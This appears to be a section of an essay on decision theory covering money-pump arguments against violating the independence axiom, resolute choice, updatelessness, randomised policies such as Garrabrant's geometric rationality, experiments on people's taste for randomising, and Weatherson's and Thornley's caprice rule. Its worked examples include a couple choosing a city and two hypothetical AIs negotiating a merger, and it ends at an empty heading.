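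### Gustafsson's replies

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice looks plausible only until someone explains how it works. He examines several ways of being resolute, mostly using the example of the coffee drinker in the Upfront Money Pump. She could keep her one lump of sugar (A) by planning to refuse every offer.

The coffee drinker's case differs from a violation of independence in a way that affects some of his replies. At the last offer, she prefers three lumps (C) to one (A). She already had this preference when she made her plan, so she never wanted to choose A over C at that node. The person in the worked example did want, at the start, to keep B if E occurred, so that person's plan carries out an earlier preference about that choice.

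**Choosing against one's preference.** The simplest way to be resolute is to follow the plan while still preferring to depart from it. Gustafsson attributes this view to the philosopher David Gauthier and to Buchak. He objects that an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about, so it is irrational for an agent to choose B if it prefers A all things considered.

Gauthier defends keeping to the plan by arguing that it has left the agent better off than she would have been without one. This is true in the worked example. After E she holds B, but without the plan she would have paid the fee and would hold B less the fee. Gustafsson answers that she cannot go back to having no plan at the later node. Her options there are A and B, and she prefers A.

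This reply works against a violator of independence who admits that she prefers A to B after E. Unlike the coffee drinker, she can say that her earlier self wanted her to keep B, but she must then explain why an earlier preference should override a present one. Someone who agrees with Machina avoids the reply by denying that she prefers A in this situation.

**Revising one's preferences.** In some of his writings, McClennen suggested that an agent that adopts a plan comes to prefer acting on it. The coffee drinker would then prefer one lump to every alternative and so have no reason to trade. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to replace its preferences to escape exploitation, the original preferences still seem irrational.

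He says much the same about evidence from Arkes and colleagues (2016) that people do not let others pump them continuously. If people escape by changing their preferences, they seem to have learned the lesson of the money-pump arguments.

The reply is strong against a violator of independence who revises her preferences outright. If she comes to prefer B to A and still prefers BpC to ApC, she no longer violates the axiom with these lotteries. The reply is weaker if she prefers B only after facing the risk of C and would choose A over B if she had not faced it. She has then kept her original preferences, and the dispute is again about whether past risks may matter.

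Gustafsson also argues that revising one's preferences is an extra option, missing from the original decision tree. If we add it, we can attach a cost to it. In the worked example, the agent values the two lotteries at 0.56 and 0.54, so she would rather pay the exploiter than revise her preferences if revision had a cost worth more than 0.02. This argument does not depend on cyclic preferences. But it applies only if becoming resolute is a separate act that can have a cost, and an agent that has always kept its plans never has to perform that act.

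On another account, adopting a plan binds the agent, who can then no longer depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because a person who has made a plan can still break it. He adds that binding oneself is again an extra option. For Odysseus, sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast was a different option from sailing past them untied.

Both points apply equally to violations of independence. The exploiter's first offer is itself a way for the agent to bind herself, because accepting it gives her a slightly worse version of BpC and removes the later choice. If she could bind herself for less than his fee, she would do that instead. This would save her money in that tree, but it would not show that she can avoid the loss when no such option exists.

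McClennen later suggested that an agent might keep its ordinary preferences but also have a second-order preference for steadfastness, which determines its choices. Gustafsson replies that the axioms apply to an agent's overall preferences, which include any concern for steadfastness that affects its choices.

This point about how to describe the agent applies equally to one who violates independence. If she keeps B because she values steadfastness, then overall she prefers keeping B as planned to taking A in breach of the plan. We then have to ask whether that preference is reasonable.

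**Outcomes that include the plan.** An agent may care about how it reached an outcome as well as what it gets. The essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who keeps paying to move between cities and ends up where he started. If he values the route and not the place, he may have got what he paid for. Similarly, "B, as planned" may be a different outcome from "B", and an agent may prefer it to "A, in breach of the plan".

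Gustafsson grants that once outcomes include so much, the pump may no longer be possible as described. But he objects that such preferences are unreasonable. Having once adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it now, and the reasons for adopting it may no longer hold. He acknowledges that this objection goes beyond a purely formal decision theory, which does not restrict what an agent may care about.

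Gustafsson's reply is somewhat weaker against violations of independence. Part of his case against the coffee drinker is that, apart from the plan, she always preferred to choose C over A at the last node. The corresponding claim is false of the person in the worked example. This person adopted the plan because of the shape of the whole lottery, and separability is supposed to settle whether that reason lapses when E occurs. Gustafsson cannot assume that it lapses without relying on separability, which is the assumption he is defending.

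His case is stronger against an agent who only wants to avoid being money-pumped. After E, the exploiter offers A for B at no charge. The agent isn't pumped whether she accepts or refuses, so wanting to avoid a pump gives her no reason to keep B. She would predict the swap, and at the start she would again have to choose between paying and ending up with ApC. Gustafsson's argument that concern about exploitation does not change the later choices in the Upfront Money Pump applies here too.

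Describing outcomes this finely also creates a problem for the violator. If getting nothing after a risk that might have gone either way is a different outcome from getting nothing in a fresh gamble, the B she keeps after E is not the B she ranked below A. Her preferences may then not violate independence, so her defence justifies her behaviour without showing that violating the axiom is rational.

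An agent with a still weaker form of resoluteness keeps to her plan only when she does not prefer to depart from it. She cannot avoid the pump this way, because the pump works by giving her a strict preference for A.

### Updatelessness

Gustafsson's critics also appeal to updatelessness. An updateless agent acts on the policy that looked best before it learned which branch it was in. It can still use evidence, since a policy can prescribe different actions for different observations, but it continues to care about branches that the evidence has ruled out.

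In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid on tails. Once the agent knows the coin has landed tails, paying gains it nothing. An updateless agent still pays, because it follows the policy that had the highest expected value before the toss. Paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with zero for refusing.

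*On Money-Pump Arguments* concludes from cases of this kind that decision-tree separability is wrong, and that Gustafsson's replies to resolute choice fail because they depend on it. This criticism applies to his treatment of fine-grained outcomes, but not to his points about binding oneself, which do not need separability. In a forum exchange about completeness, Gustafsson said his case has two parts, a pump that relies on separability and a defence of separability.

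The example also gives less support to violating independence than it seems to. Counterfactual mugging rewards an agent that pays because the predictor's action in one branch depends on what the agent would do in the other. An expected utility maximiser that evaluates policies from the start would therefore pay without violating independence. In the Independence Money Pump, the agent gets C if E does not occur, whatever it would have done with A and B, so refusing A brings no benefit in that branch. To have a reason to refuse A, the agent has to care about the overall distribution of outcomes for its own sake, and counterfactual mugging does not show that it should.

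The connection between updatelessness and independence goes back to Wei Dai's 2009 post *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* on the online forum LessWrong. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when one is in the world. Dai argued that independence makes sense when p is the chance that a possible world is actual, because only one world is actual and what happens in the others should not affect what one prefers in this one. But two places in the same world can both be real, and what happens in one may affect what one wants in the other.

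In Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works, so you press C. The value of getting vaccine A yourself depends on what your copy gets, so you cannot assign it a utility on its own.

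Dai considered describing outcomes globally instead, for example as "both of us get vaccine A". The chance of being the original then no longer affects the decision. So the example shows that independence fails for outcomes that describe only what happens to one person, but not that a rational agent may violate the axiom when ranking lotteries over complete outcomes, as in the pump.

Vladimir Nesov replied that the problem arises for every kind of uncertainty, and that an agent should choose whole strategies instead of individual actions. Dai wrote up updateless decision theory two months later and has said that this discussion informed it. The first version of the theory still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematical facts, as a placeholder.

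In a 2022 comment, Scott Garrabrant, whose example of a couple choosing a city involves a randomised policy, went further and called expected utility maximisation a mistake. As far as he knew, every argument for it assumes that once an agent observes something, it stops caring about the worlds in which it would have observed something else. Others add that an agent that chooses only once, by picking a policy, has no second decision that must be consistent with the first.

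These arguments remove at most one reason for obeying independence. An updateless agent can rank policies by expected utility or by the rank-dependent formula. If it uses expected utility, its choice of policy satisfies the axiom, even if its actions look inconsistent to an observer who considers them one at a time.

In discussions of money pumps, the philosopher Elliott Thornley prefers the term "resolute choice" to "updatelessness" because he finds it more informative and less misleading. The two ideas differ, since an agent can adopt a plan and keep to it while updating all its beliefs in the ordinary way, and an updateless agent need not have adopted a plan. If the person in the worked example first learned of the tree after E had occurred, resoluteness would give her no reason to keep B. An updateless version of her would still keep B, because she would follow the policy that looked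 best before E.

### The exchange over *On The Independence Axiom*

A later LessWrong post, *On The Independence Axiom*, starts from Hammond's result and argues that an agent can safely violate the axiom by keeping dynamic consistency and giving up consequentialism. The post originally also described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps, since they never form a plan they will depart from.

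Thornley objected in the comments that sophisticated choosers who violate independence sometimes settle for a plan that is dominated from the start, which counts as being money-pumped on the usual definition. The person in the worked example does this when she pays the fee. A note added to the post accepts the correction and concludes that only resolute choice gives immunity.

Thornley also presented Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice as a dilemma. A resolute agent either acts against its preferences at the moment of choice, which seems irrational, or changes its preferences, which does not defend the original ones. The post's author answered with ergodicity economics, a programme associated with Ole Peters, in which an agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. He argued that such an agent has one preference about its whole trajectory, and that it neither changes this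 preference nor acts against it at any node.

Other commenters doubted that this example supports the post's argument. One pointed out that agents that obey independence also keep to their plans, so the post needed a case in which a fresh evaluation would recommend departing from the plan and the agent refuses. When gains and losses multiply wealth, maximising growth is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which is an ordinary expected utility rule, so the agent has no reason to depart from its plan. The author replied that maximising growth and maximising expected log wealth differ when gains and losses add to wealth, and that a mixture of both kinds of bet can produce a violation of independence. For such a mixture, though, his answer to the dilemma is essentially Machina's, that the agent's preference was always about the whole lottery.

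People with the Allais preferences take less risk when the shared 89% pays $1M and more when it pays nothing. This conflicts with one explanation in the post, that a large safety net in one branch makes it sensible to take more risk in the other. The post's other explanation, that a guarantee has a special value, fits the choices better.

One commenter argued that giving up consequentialism is no better than being money-pumped, because in both cases the agent gets less than it could have had. Judged after E, the resolute chooser does lose something, since she refuses a prize worth 1 for a gamble worth 0.933. But she ends up worse off only if B fails to pay, and if B pays she has $3M instead of $1M. The sophisticated chooser who pays the fee is worse off in every state than she would have been under another available plan.

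## Does randomising over whole policies block the pump?

So far, the plans in the pump have been definite, such as keeping B or taking A. An agent can also let chance pick its plan, for instance by tossing a coin before the exploiter's first offer and keeping B only if it lands heads. Garrabrant thinks a rational agent may strictly prefer choosing randomly like this to every definite plan. Expected utility theory rules that out because it values a random choice between two plans at the average of their values, which is never higher than the value of the better plan.

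### One draw or several

An agent can draw a whole policy at the start and follow it at every choice node, or it can make a separate draw at each choice node it reaches. The Independence Money Pump has only one choice after the first offer, so an agent that always acts on its draws faces the same overall lottery either way. For example, a half chance of keeping B is the same whether the agent makes the draw before or after E.

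The agent may not follow through on a randomised policy. At the last choice, the person in the worked example values A at 1, B at 0.933 and, by the rank-dependent formula, a coin toss between them at only 0.857. If she leaves the toss until then, she will not toss, because she would rather take A. If she tosses at the start and the coin picks B, she has to stick with B at the last choice while preferring A, so a randomised policy needs the same resoluteness as a definite one.

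One of Garrabrant's critics objects that nobody can randomise their own actions, because probabilities describe what an agent knows, and an agent with all the information that determines its choice knows what it will do. This seems too strong, since an agent can let its action depend on a coin it has not yet seen. But once it has seen the coin, it must act on the result without reconsidering which action it now prefers, which the critic calls a refusal to update.

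### Liking and disliking mixtures

Whether an agent has any use for a randomised policy depends on how it ranks a mixture of two lotteries against the lotteries themselves:

- If its preferences are quasi-concave, it never ranks a mixture below both parts. It may like mixtures, in the sense of ranking some of them above both parts.
- If its preferences are quasi-convex, it never ranks a mixture above both parts, and it may dislike mixtures.
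- If its preferences satisfy betweenness, an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between each of them and any mixture of the two. It neither likes nor dislikes mixing as such.

Independence implies betweenness, but an agent can satisfy betweenness and still violate independence. If we plot lotteries over three prizes, with the chance of the worst prize on one axis and the chance of the best on the other, betweenness makes the agent's indifference curves straight lines, and independence also makes them parallel.

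In *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, Gul and Lantto (1990) argued that betweenness is the condition a theory of choice over time needs. They proved that, for agents whose choices in every tree fit a single continuous ranking of overall lotteries, betweenness holds exactly when the agent can decide what to do at one final choice node without knowing the plan for the others. Their example is a commuter who finds two plans equally good and no other plan better: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Betweenness then makes "drive if it rains, walk if it is sunny" just as good. An agent that likes or dislikes mixtures might rank this combination differently.

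Betweenness does not by itself block the Independence Money Pump. The pump requires only A ≻ B and BpC ≻ ApC, and an agent can have both preferences while being neutral about mixing. Gul and Lantto's agents avoid the loss because they follow their ranking of overall lotteries at every node, so they keep B as planned.

### How much commitment the pump requires

The person in the worked example dislikes mixtures because her weights are pessimistic. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) note in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* that rank-dependent preferences with such weights rule out a strict preference for mixtures.

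Suppose she declines the first offer under a policy that keeps B with probability r and otherwise takes A. E occurs with probability 2/3, and B pays off half the time, so her chance of $3M is r/3. Her chance of at least $1M is 2/3 − r/3. As $3M has a utility 1.8 higher than $1M, she values declining at

w(2/3 − r/3) + 1.8·w(r/3).

| Chance of keeping B (r) | Chance of $3M | Chance of at least $1M | Value of declining |
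|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.490 |
| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.417 | 0.520 |
| 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.367 | 0.542 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.560 |

As r, the probability of keeping B, increases from zero, the value of the randomised plan first falls and then rises. It falls because a small chance of keeping B lowers her chance of getting anything, and she gives little weight to the small chance of $3M she gets in return. Until r reaches about 0.55, she would do better to plan on taking A for certain.

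Paying the fee is worth 0.54 to her, so declining is better only if r is above about 0.89. Her best policy is to keep B with certainty, so randomising gives her no advantage over a definite plan. If her policy leaves much to chance, she is still willing to pay the exploiter.

The same numbers apply if r is the probability that she keeps a resolution. Someone who keeps four out of five values declining at 0.527, so she should still pay. The resolute chooser of the previous section therefore escapes the pump only if she can be nearly certain that she will keep her resolution.

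### Geometric rationality and the couple's move

A randomised policy is more attractive to an agent that likes mixtures, and Garrabrant describes one. He calls an agent geometrically rational if it ranks lotteries in the following way. There are several utility functions, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The agent works out the expected utility of a lottery according to each function, and then combines these figures by a weighted geometric mean. With two functions U₁ and U₂ of equal weight, the value of a lottery L is

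√(E[U₁(L)] × E[U₂(L)]).

Ranking lotteries by this value is the same as ranking them by the product of the two expected utilities. With only one utility function, the rule ranks them by expected utility.

The agent here averages over outcomes before taking the geometric mean over utility functions, and the order matters. An agent that took a geometric mean over outcomes would maximise the expected logarithm of a single utility, as gamblers do when they follow the Kelly rule for sizing bets, so it would satisfy independence. Garrabrant says his definition has more to do with Nash bargaining, in which two parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains.

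Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like best and Alice likes about as much as Boston. He gives no utilities for the cities, so the ones below are only illustrative.

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Boston | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
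| California | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

If they must choose between Atlanta and Boston, they choose Boston. Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of getting the job. They will go to California if he gets it, but must decide where to go if he does not.

| Fallback | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.585 |
| Boston | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.552 |

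Atlanta is now the better fallback. Bob already expects a great deal from the chance of California, so for the remaining 20% the couple choose the city Alice prefers. They prefer Boston to Atlanta when each is offered on its own, but they prefer Atlanta to Boston when each comes with the same 80% chance of California. This full reversal violates even the weak version of independence.

Suppose the couple adopt the policy "California, otherwise Atlanta" and then learn that Bob did not get the job. An exploiter can now offer them Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, they will pay, even though they could have planned on Boston for free.

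That version relies on a lack of foresight, but the Independence Money Pump works on the couple even if they look ahead. They start with "California, otherwise Atlanta", and they know that if the job falls through they can switch to Boston for free. If they would switch, declining the exploiter's first offer is worth only 0.552. If his fee lowers each person's utility by 0.01, paying it is worth 0.67 × 0.85 = 0.570, so they pay to prevent themselves from switching later.

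Garrabrant answers that the couple do not want to switch, because Bob did well in the worlds where he got the job, and they still count those worlds after learning that they are not in one. Garrabrant extends this to a couple who accepted the job without ever discussing a fallback, only for the funding to disappear overnight. They may still reason that they would have chosen Atlanta if they had considered this possibility in advance, and so move there.

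This is the updateless reply from the previous section with a reason added. Someone who keeps B in the $1M/$3M case has to explain why a risk she has already survived should affect her choice. The couple can explain this because they care about dividing expectations fairly between two people, and Bob's expectation included California. Their answer depends on the claim that fairness applies to expectations even after one knows how things turned out.

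### Paying to draw again

The couple did not need a coin in the California case, because the uncertainty about the job already divided the chances between them. Without California, they want a coin. If they move to Atlanta with probability q and to Boston otherwise, the product of their expected utilities is

(0.6 + 0.4q)(0.6 − 0.3q).

The product of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities is highest when the probability q of moving to Atlanta is 1/4. Alice then expects 0.7 and Bob 0.525, which gives a product of 0.3675, compared with 0.36 for Boston and 0.30 for Atlanta. The couple should therefore randomise, for example by drawing a card and moving to Atlanta if it is a spade.

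Once they have seen the card, they again have a definite city. If they update on the result, Boston is worth 0.36 and a fresh draw is worth 0.3675, so they would pay a little to draw again. They would be even more willing to pay if the card had sent them to Atlanta. Suppose paying for each new card lowers both utilities by 0.005. A fresh draw is then worth 0.695 × 0.52 = 0.361, still more than Boston's 0.36. After the second card, they would pay for a third for the same reason.

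Foresight doesn't prevent this. An exploiter can use the method of the Constant-Outcomes Money Pump:

1. Before the draw, he offers to take a fee of 0.0025 from each of them and make no further offers.
2. If they decline, he waits until they have drawn, and then offers a fresh draw for a fee of 0.005 from each.

The couple foresee that they will accept the later offer whichever city comes up. Declining the first offer is therefore worth 0.361 and paying at once is worth 0.364, so they pay. If they had refused both offers, they would have had the same draw for free.

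So a taste for mixing creates another pump, which requires no third prize like California, only a mixture that the agent strictly prefers to both of its parts. The person in the worked example is safe from this pump because her preferences are quasi-convex, as Green's proof shows. If such an agent accepts a mixture in exchange for a sure sum, she must like at least one part of the mixture at least as much as the sum. The same is true at every later swap. Tracing those parts through to the last swap leads to a lottery she likes at least as much as her original sum. That lottery must offer some chance of at least that sum, so the whole package cannot be certain to leave her with less than she started with.

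*Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) describes the same difficulty. Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries, but prefers a coin toss between them to either, will want to toss again once the coin has landed. The problem is worse if she prefers one of the two lotteries, because then she will never willingly go through with the other. This is the couple's problem, since they prefer Boston to Atlanta.

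The problem matters in game theory, where some games have an equilibrium only if the players randomise. Unless they can commit to their draws, each player must be willing to take whatever action her draw selects. Players who strictly dislike mixtures would rather choose one action outright, so such a game may have no equilibrium for them. Players who like mixtures may have one, but will want to draw again after seeing the result.

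Dekel and colleagues also examined players who give up reduction, as Segal proposed, and so may care how many stages a lottery has. Suppose a player sees her own draw as the first stage and replaces each of its results with the sure amount she considers equally good. She then never ranks the draw above its best result, which removes the pump but also her reason for randomising.

### The mother's coin

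Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, answered the charge that someone who likes mixtures must keep tossing a coin. In his example, a mother with one treat and two children tosses a coin to decide who gets it, and Abbie wins. Ben points out that his mother prefers a toss to simply giving Abbie the treat, and asks her to toss again. Most parents would refuse, because Ben has had his chance.

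Machina considers her refusal consistent with her preferences, because Ben's half chance was a real part of the lottery she chose and still counts after he has lost. Giving Abbie the treat now completes the fair lottery, whereas giving it to her without a toss would have been a different and less fair act.

A defender of expected utility can accept all of this and still reply, as before, that the fair procedure is part of the outcome. After the toss, handing over the treat gives the agent the outcome she wanted. A second toss would add nothing, so no exploiter can sell her one. On this view, she is maximising expected utility over outcomes that include the procedure.

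Gul and Lantto treat the example similarly. They suggest that it depends on fairness and an indivisible prize, and that it may matter less for a theory of rational behaviour under uncertainty. In their view, an agent with no concern for fairness should not object to choosing an option again if it was best at the start and is still available.

The couple's preferences are harder to redescribe. One critic of Garrabrant proposes that their joint utility function should depend on whether Bob got the job. "Atlanta, when no offer came" can then have higher utility than "Boston, when no offer came", and the couple can plan on Atlanta without violating independence. The critic finds it odd for an agent's preferences between cities to depend on its own probabilities, and wants them to depend on facts about the world instead.

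This works for any single probability of the job, but it doesn't match the couple's choices as the probability varies. With the illustrative utilities, they prefer Boston as a definite fallback if the chance of the California job is below about 21%, and Atlanta if it is higher. So when the offer doesn't come, they move to Boston if its chance was 10%, but to Atlanta if its chance was 80%. A utility function can reproduce this only if the outcomes also record how likely the offer was, which is the kind of dependence the critic wanted to avoid.

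The remaining question is whether chances can matter for their own sake. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects help to define its ends, so that it values prospects for more than the outcomes they may lead to, we cannot show that its behaviour over time is irrational by its own standards. The mother and the couple plausibly care about chances in this way, because people do care about having had a fair chance. It is less clear that someone gambling for $3M does.

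### Two AIs that want to merge

In an example from Wei Dai, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if its item makes up at least 60% of the accessible universe, and 0 otherwise. Only one can succeed, and both can fail, by fighting a destructive war or by taking half each.

The two AIs could avoid this by building a new AI and handing over all their resources to it. If the new AI maximises the sum of their utilities and staples are slightly easier to make, it is certain to pursue staples, because that gives the higher expected sum. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. If the two AIs are evenly matched, both would accept a new AI that gave each goal a roughly 50% chance of success. But an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers an even chance of two goals to getting the better one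 for certain. Dai concluded that two agents that obey the axioms might only agree to merge into an agent that violates them.

A reply to Dai proposes that the AIs toss a coin they both trust, then build an AI that maximises only the winner's utility function. Each original AI has a half chance of winning, and the new AI satisfies independence. It never ranks a mixture of two options above both of them, so it won't pay for another toss.

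The merger is a randomised policy that survives the repeated-draw pump, but only because the parties can bind themselves to the result of the toss. The losing AI would like to toss again, but it has already handed over its resources, and the new AI has no reason to agree. Building the new AI binds the parties as resoluteness binds the couple. In a decision tree where the parties couldn't bind themselves, the losing AI would be in the same position as the couple after an unwelcome card.

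The coin also doesn't have to be fair. An AI that thinks it has a 30% chance of winning a war gains from any merger that gives its goal better odds, so the terms depend on how strong each side is and how likely they are to destroy each other.

### Objections to the couple's rule

Some of Garrabrant's critics think the couple could do better than randomise. One proposes an insurance contract under which, if the California job falls through, the couple move to Boston and Bob compensates Alice. This could leave both better off than a promise to randomise.

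With the illustrative utilities the transfer would go the other way, but the point holds. The card draw without California gives Alice 0.7 and Bob 0.525. If they could transfer utility one for one, they could move to Atlanta for certain and Alice could transfer 0.25 to Bob. That would leave her with 0.75 and him with 0.55, which is better for both than the draw. Garrabrant agrees that a couple who can make transfers at a fixed rate should maximise the sum of their utilities and compensate each other afterwards. He chose the decision of where to spend the rest of their lives because there may be no efficient way to compensate someone for a decision that large.

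A second objection appeals to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose a group and each of its members satisfy the axioms of expected utility. If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, it must rank options by a weighted sum of their utilities. Such a sum never ranks a draw above the best definite option. For the couple to prefer Boston to Atlanta on this basis, Bob's weight would have to be more than 4/3 of Alice's, and Boston would then remain the better fallback whatever the chance of California. The critic who raises the theorem concludes that the product rule is a procedure for settling disputes, perhaps a useful one, but does not express a preference.

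Harsanyi's theorem cannot settle the dispute by itself, because it assumes that the group satisfies independence, which Garrabrant denies. One can accept the theorem and take it as a reason to doubt that groups should obey independence. Garrabrant asks why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple does not. He thinks a single person may also want to treat their own different kinds of preferences this way.

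Another commenter tried to show where the product rule might come from. Suppose an agent needs two pieces to finish a puzzle, and each of two subagents is responsible for finding one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of finding each piece. But this does not support a preference for randomising. If the couple's utilities are treated as chances of finding the pieces, one search strategy gives 1 and 0.3, and another gives 0.6 and 0.6. Choosing the first strategy with probability 1/4 and the second otherwise gives a chance of success of 1/4 × 0.30 + 3/4 × 0.36 = 0.345. This is lower than the 0.36 from always choosing the second, so an agent that wanted to finish the puzzle would not randomise. The product rule gives 0.3675 because it multiplies the average chances, even though a single draw determines both chances together.

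The most direct challenge comes from a result in ethics. *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson 2021) criticises the view that increases in expected well-being matter more for people whose expected well-being is lower. This view takes each person's expected well-being, applies a function that gives less weight to gains at higher levels, and adds up the results. If the function is the logarithm, this ranks options in the same way as the product of the expectations. So if the couple's utilities measure well-being, their rule is one version of this view.

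His argument uses a fair coin followed by a choice on each side. The numbers here fit his case to the couple's rule.

| Coin and choice | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, equal option | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Heads, unequal option | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Tails, equal option | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tails, unequal option | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

A couple who apply the rule after the coin has landed choose the equal option whichever way it lands, so each of them expects 0.5 at the start. If they had planned to choose the unequal option either way, each would have expected (0.8 + 0.25)/2 = 0.525. The rule therefore lowers the expectations of both people it was supposed to treat fairly, even though no one is exploiting them.

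An updateless couple avoid this. From the start, the unequal plan is worth 0.525² = 0.276 and the equal plan 0.25, so they choose the unequal plan and keep to it. Gustafsson objects that this kind of repair has to privilege one moment from which to calculate expectations. The choice of moment is especially awkward with more than one decision-maker. Suppose Alice decides after heads and Bob decides after tails, and each calculates from their first ever choice, which is this one. They choose the equal option again, and both expect less than they could have had. Calculating everyone's expectations from the beginning of time would solve that problem, but it is doubtful that people who might never have existed had any expected well-being then.

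Gustafsson also objects that the repaired rule no longer does what it was meant to do. After heads, the couple raise Alice to 0.8 and leave Bob with 0.25, although no uncertainty remains. They can reply, as Machina's mother does, that Bob had an equal chance of being the lucky one. Gustafsson sees no reason to give weight to expectations from before the toss once the coin has landed. The disagreement is again about separability, but here rejecting it is visibly worse for a particular person, Bob. Someone drawn to the rule by concern for whoever is worse off may find that hard to accept.

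### Do people pay to randomise?

Experiments suggest that many people like mixtures. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people the same questions several times, sometimes far apart and sometimes in a row after warning them that the question would repeat. A large majority gave varying answers in both cases. Agranov and Ortoleva's 2022 overview reports that 71% did so when the repetitions came in a row, almost always on questions where neither option was clearly better. When these participants could pay for a coin flip to choose for them, 29% did.

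Agranov and Ortoleva's overview reports similar results from other groups:

- Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) offered a free coin flip, and 53% of people took it. They also found that 14% of applicants to German universities submitted inconsistent rankings of universities when only one ranking, picked at random, would count.
- Feldman and Rehbeck let people choose from a wide range of mixtures and then confirm their choice. Almost all of them (95%) randomised at least once, and about 45% of all choices were mixtures.
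- Permana (2020) offered "I am not sure what to choose" as an option that led to a random draw. People chose it less than 10% of the time, so the wording seems to matter.

A more recent experiment by Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the original finding. Task difficulty and cognitive load did not explain the randomising. People randomised more when the striking features of two lotteries, such as the probabilities of their extreme outcomes, conflicted.

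Some of the evidence closely fits Machina's example of the mother. In a study by Miao and Zhong (2018), people divided money between themselves and someone else and could choose any mixture of two allocations, and about half preferred a mixture. Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher (2013) offered a choice between €7.50 for oneself, €5 for each of two people, and a coin flip between these. About a third of people chose the coin flip, compared with 6% when both options were goods only for themselves. These results support the idea that fairness explains part of the taste for mixing, but it cannot explain all of it, since people also randomise between gambles that affect nobody else.

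Agranov and Ortoleva note that two explanations fit these results. People may have complete preferences that violate betweenness, as the couple do, or they may be unable to compare the options and so use the coin. The second explanation involves preferential gaps and does not require a violation of independence. Agranov and Ortoleva also accept that changing preferences and mistakes produce some of the variation.

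The repeated-draw pump works only if the person will pay for a coin flip and then, after seeing how the coin landed, pay again for another flip. In a field experiment by the economist Steven Levitt (2021), people who flipped a coin over difficult decisions in their own lives tended to do what the coin indicated. If that is typical, many people who like to randomise also keep to the result, so an exploiter who sold them one flip would have trouble selling them a second.

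## What is the caprice rule, and which money pumps does it stop?

An agent that cannot compare two options has a preferential gap between them, and it can pick either one without acting against any preference. But a series of such picks can leave it worse off. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, which is worse than A, having no preference between the options in either swap. The caprice rule lets the agent pick freely as long as its choices do not add up to a loss of this kind.

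### From vague beliefs to incomplete preferences

The name comes from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, who defended the rule in *Decision making with imprecise probabilities* (2008). He was interested in agents whose evidence does not support exact probabilities. We can represent such an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, which may give a bet a range of expected values. If the range is $30 to $40, the agent prefers the bet to $29 and prefers $41 to the bet, but has no preference between the bet and any sum within that range.

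In an early statement of the rule, Weatherson wrote that "there should be as few restrictions on rational choice as possible", as long as nobody chooses an option over one they strictly prefer. Applied to one choice at a time, this rule permits a sure loss. Someone with $37 could swap it for the bet and then swap the bet for $32, losing $5 without going against a strict preference in either swap.

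Weatherson therefore applied the rule to sets of choices. A set is permissible only if, on at least one of the agent's probability functions, every option she chose is worth at least as much as the option she rejected. The two swaps fail this test, because the bet would have to be worth at least $37 to justify the first and at most $32 to justify the second.

In 2023 Thornley adapted the rule for agents whose gaps in their preferences come from their values, not their beliefs. Such an agent has several utility functions, and it strictly prefers one result to another if the first ranks at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. Thornley's rule says "Don't make a sequence of trades (with result X) if there's another available sequence" whose result the agent strictly prefers to X. The agent then picks arbitrarily or at random from the remaining sequences.

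Weatherson's version of the rule requires a single function that supports all the agent's choices, whereas Thornley's rejects a sequence only if some particular alternative beats it. In one of Weatherson's examples, a box contains red and black marbles in an unknown proportion, and the agent can have $1 if the next marble is red, $1 if it is black, or 45 cents for sure. Thornley's version allows the agent to take the 45 cents, but Weatherson's forbids it. Choosing the 45 cents over the bet on red requires the chance of red to be at most 45%, and choosing it over the bet on black requires that chance to be at least 55%. Weatherson admitted that this result is not intuitively compelling.

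Thornley's test, applied to probability functions, allows the agent to take the 45 cents, because neither bet is better than 45 cents on every function. But if the agent can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, that plan is worth 50 cents whatever the proportion of marbles, so Thornley's test also forbids taking the 45 cents. The two versions give the same results for all the pumps below.

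### The single-souring pump

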